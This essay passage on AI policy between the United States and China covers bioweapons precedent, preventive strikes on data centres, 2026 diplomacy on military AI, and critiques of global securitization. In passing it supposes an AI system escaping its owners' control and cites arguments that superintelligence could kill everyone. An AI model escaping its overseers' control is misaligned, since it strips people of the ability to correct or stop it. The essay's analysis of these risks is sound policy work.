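A government can sometimes protect its nation and humanity with the same policy. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, more than two years before the convention banning them opened for signature. He had reasons of national interest for doing so. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were too unpredictable to be of much use to its forces. Biological weapons were also cheap, so a country that could afford better weapons would be worse off if everybody developed them.

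The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then cheated. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2023) says the Soviet programme became the largest biological weapons programme in history and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. He questions whether Sears should have counted the convention as a success. It did establish a rule against biological weapons that governments still publicly accept, but it left humanity exposed to the danger it was supposed to remove.

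The episode also counts against the idea that restraint means defeat. The United States didn't lose the Cold War even though it stopped and its rival continued. Restraint worked because other weapons compensated for what the Americans had given up. If Aschenbrenner is right about the power of superintelligence, a country that renounced it might have no such substitute.

For AI, the clearest example is preventing the theft of model weights, which keeps the weights from criminals as well as from China. Screening for biological misuse also serves both aims, because an engineered disease would cross borders whoever released it. Developers can train models to refuse to help design pathogens, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* lists help with bioweapons and the hacking of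 infrastructure among the risks that concern both Washington and Beijing.

A rough test is whether a country would be glad to see its rival adopt the same measure. Americans are safer if Chinese laboratories screen for bioweapons, and they should also want China to guard its most dangerous models against criminals. Officials can pursue such measures without settling whether the goal is to defend the nation or humanity. Such measures can still have awkward side effects. Katzke and Futerman warned that a rival who can't steal a decisive model has more reason to attack the project building it.

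### When the aims conflict

A preventive attack on a rival's data centres fails this test completely, since no country wants its rival to do the same. Suppose American intelligence officers conclude that a Chinese data centre is a few months away from producing a superintelligence. A strike might preserve the American position, and a president whose only duty is to the United States might accept the risk of war. People in India, Brazil and Nigeria would share that risk without any say in the decision, and would gain much less from an American lead.

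The risk could be very large. Lewis-Jones cites 15 war games of a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, three of which ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. A war over Taiwan is different from a raid on a data centre, and the share of games that went nuclear isn't a reliable estimate of how often real wars would. But the games suggest that leaders who start a war with limited aims may not be able to keep it limited.

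The conflict is less clear if the Chinese system is likely to escape its owners' control. A strike could then protect everyone, including people in China. But it would also remove the attacking country's main competitor, so the officials deciding on it would have a strong motive to believe the worst about the system. The threat of force could also support an agreement. Futerman suggested that two countries able to monitor each other might both refrain from building superintelligence because each knew that the other might attack a secret project. Keeping the peace this way would require good surveillance and calm decisions, because a false alarm could start a war.

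Lewis-Jones, writing about nuclear weapons, argues that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states come to see them as part of their own national interest. This is a useful reminder that the two aims need not conflict. The argument helps most with screening and preventing the theft of model weights, where officials can already see the national benefit, and least when a government thinks it can gain a lot by taking a risk that falls mostly on other people.

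### What governments agreed to in 2026

Diplomats had several opportunities in 2026 to put a common interest ahead of competition in AI. The table shows the main proposals and their outcomes.

| Event | Proposal | Who accepted | Who refused, or what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, February | Twenty non-binding principles | 45 states so far, including Britain, France, Japan and Ukraine | The United States and China |
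| Open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, July | US support for an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | Trump rejected new rules in September |
| Trump–Xi summit, September | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | The United States and China | A definition of an incident |
| UN weapons conference, November | Negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons | About 100 states wanted binding rules | The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them |
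| Trump–Xi meeting, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Both leaders, according to the US Treasury secretary | A written text |

The February summit was the third on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed the principles at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsements in all. More than 60 countries had endorsed the previous summit's document, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

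The principles were mild. REAIM (2026) began by affirming that military AI can protect civilians and help commanders make better decisions. Signatories accepted human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and agreed to share information about their oversight of military AI "where consistent with national security". The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, so its refusal was a change of policy.

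China had objected to the 2024 document mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. But two months after that summit, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control such decisions, so China was evidently willing to make a commitment to the United States that it wouldn't make at the summit.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, their expert group agreed in September on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a point that had divided them for years. Campaigners hoped that the review conference in November, which meets only every five years, would open treaty negotiations based on the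 text. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) used the language of macrosecuritization, warning of "existential dangers" and of devastating consequences for humanity.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the negotiations and wanted to complete a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a report in *The Guardian*. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on November 21.

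Nations agreed to two more years of UN talks on autonomous weapons to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, but they did not commit to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

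The convention's consensus rule makes it hard for a common interest to prevail, because one determined government can block all the others. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention and would probably get stronger rules, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not sign.

Trump and Xi made more progress with each other. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In September, in Washington, they agreed to set up the channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to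 set up AI safety channel* (2026). (They agreed to call AI "super intelligence" as well, so the term in their statements covers far more than machines that surpass humans.)

On November 19 the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi in more general terms, on working together to keep AI "under human control".

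Bessent said that AI should not act by itself in "major" military actions, but he didn't define "major." A human with four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would also satisfy his condition. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments specify which decisions humans must make.

Both governments kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.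 At the same summit, Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators had attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

If Sears was right that agreement among great powers matters most, an understanding between Trump and Xi could matter more than 45 signatures from other countries. But so far they have agreed mainly to things that weaken neither side's position. A limit on how fast either country develops AI would be a much better test of whether they fear the technology more than they fear each other.

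### The case against speaking for humanity

Some scholars oppose macrosecuritization. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) responded to an earlier article in which Sears argued for a security policy centred on human survival. They accept that threats to human survival may be real, but object to extending the methods of national security to the whole planet.

One objection is that the word "humanity" sounds more neutral than it is. People have often used it while excluding those they considered savages. Even when it includes everyone, it can hide large differences in who creates a danger and who suffers from it. Belfield quotes Sears admitting that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference" in order to create a single humanity.

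Hobson and Corry also worry about who would decide. Securitization grew out of the experience of sovereign states, which claim the right to set rules aside in an emergency. If someone declares an emergency for the planet, that right would probably go to whoever is already powerful. If the United States and China created an agency to approve every large AI project in the world, it might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also keep India or Brazil from ever catching up, and anyone who complained would appear to be putting humanity at risk.

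Hobson and Corry's third concern is that combining the urgency of a threat with the breadth of a risk could justify controls on nearly everything. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilization. In their view, the hypothesis leads towards surveillance of the entire planet.

These are good reasons to be careful about who would run a global agency and how others could challenge it, but weaker reasons to avoid one. National securitization also concentrates power and spreads surveillance, and gives foreigners even less say. Hobson and Corry mostly raise questions about what could go wrong. They don't show that a narrower system, such as inspections of the few sites able to train the largest models, would have to grow into a world police force.

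### Managing the risk instead

Governments could also treat AI as a risk to manage rather than a matter of survival. They would test models before release, report accidents, secure model weights, screen for bioweapons and warn each other when a system got out of control. Much of what Trump and Xi agreed to in September fits this approach. It doesn't depend on having an enemy, so rivals can take part without first becoming friends, and a modest measure that works may build some trust for the next one.

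This approach is slow, and it depends on officials continuing to do dull work after the public has lost interest. It also does little about the race itself, since two countries could report every accident promptly while both trained more dangerous systems as fast as they could.

Small risks add up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year. A president who serves for eight years faces a chance of about 8 percent and may reasonably decide that other problems are more urgent. Over a century, though, the chance is about 63 percent. The article on technological lock-in argues that nuclear deterrence works this way, with each generation getting most of the benefit and leaving much of the danger to later ones.

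The article suggests that AI could follow the same pattern, using an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In their image, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a company five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows where the top is. A risk manager who judges one rung at a time might approve every step, because each looks much like the last.

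Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on test results that would stop any further training. Officials could then apply a rule instead of negotiating again at each stage. But the rule could halt a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so Washington and Beijing would probably adopt it only if someone convinced them both that their survival was at stake.
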